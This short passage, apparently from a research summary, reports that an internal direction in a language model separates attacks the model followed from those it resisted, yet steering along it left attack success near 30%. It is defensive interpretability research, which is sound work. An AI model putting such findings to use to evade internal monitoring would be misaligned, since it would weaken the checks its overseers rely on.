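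A signal inside the model can also identify attacks even when changing that signal does not reliably stop them. Russinovich found a direction that clearly separated attacks the model followed from those it resisted, but steering the model along it left the attack success rate at about 30%.
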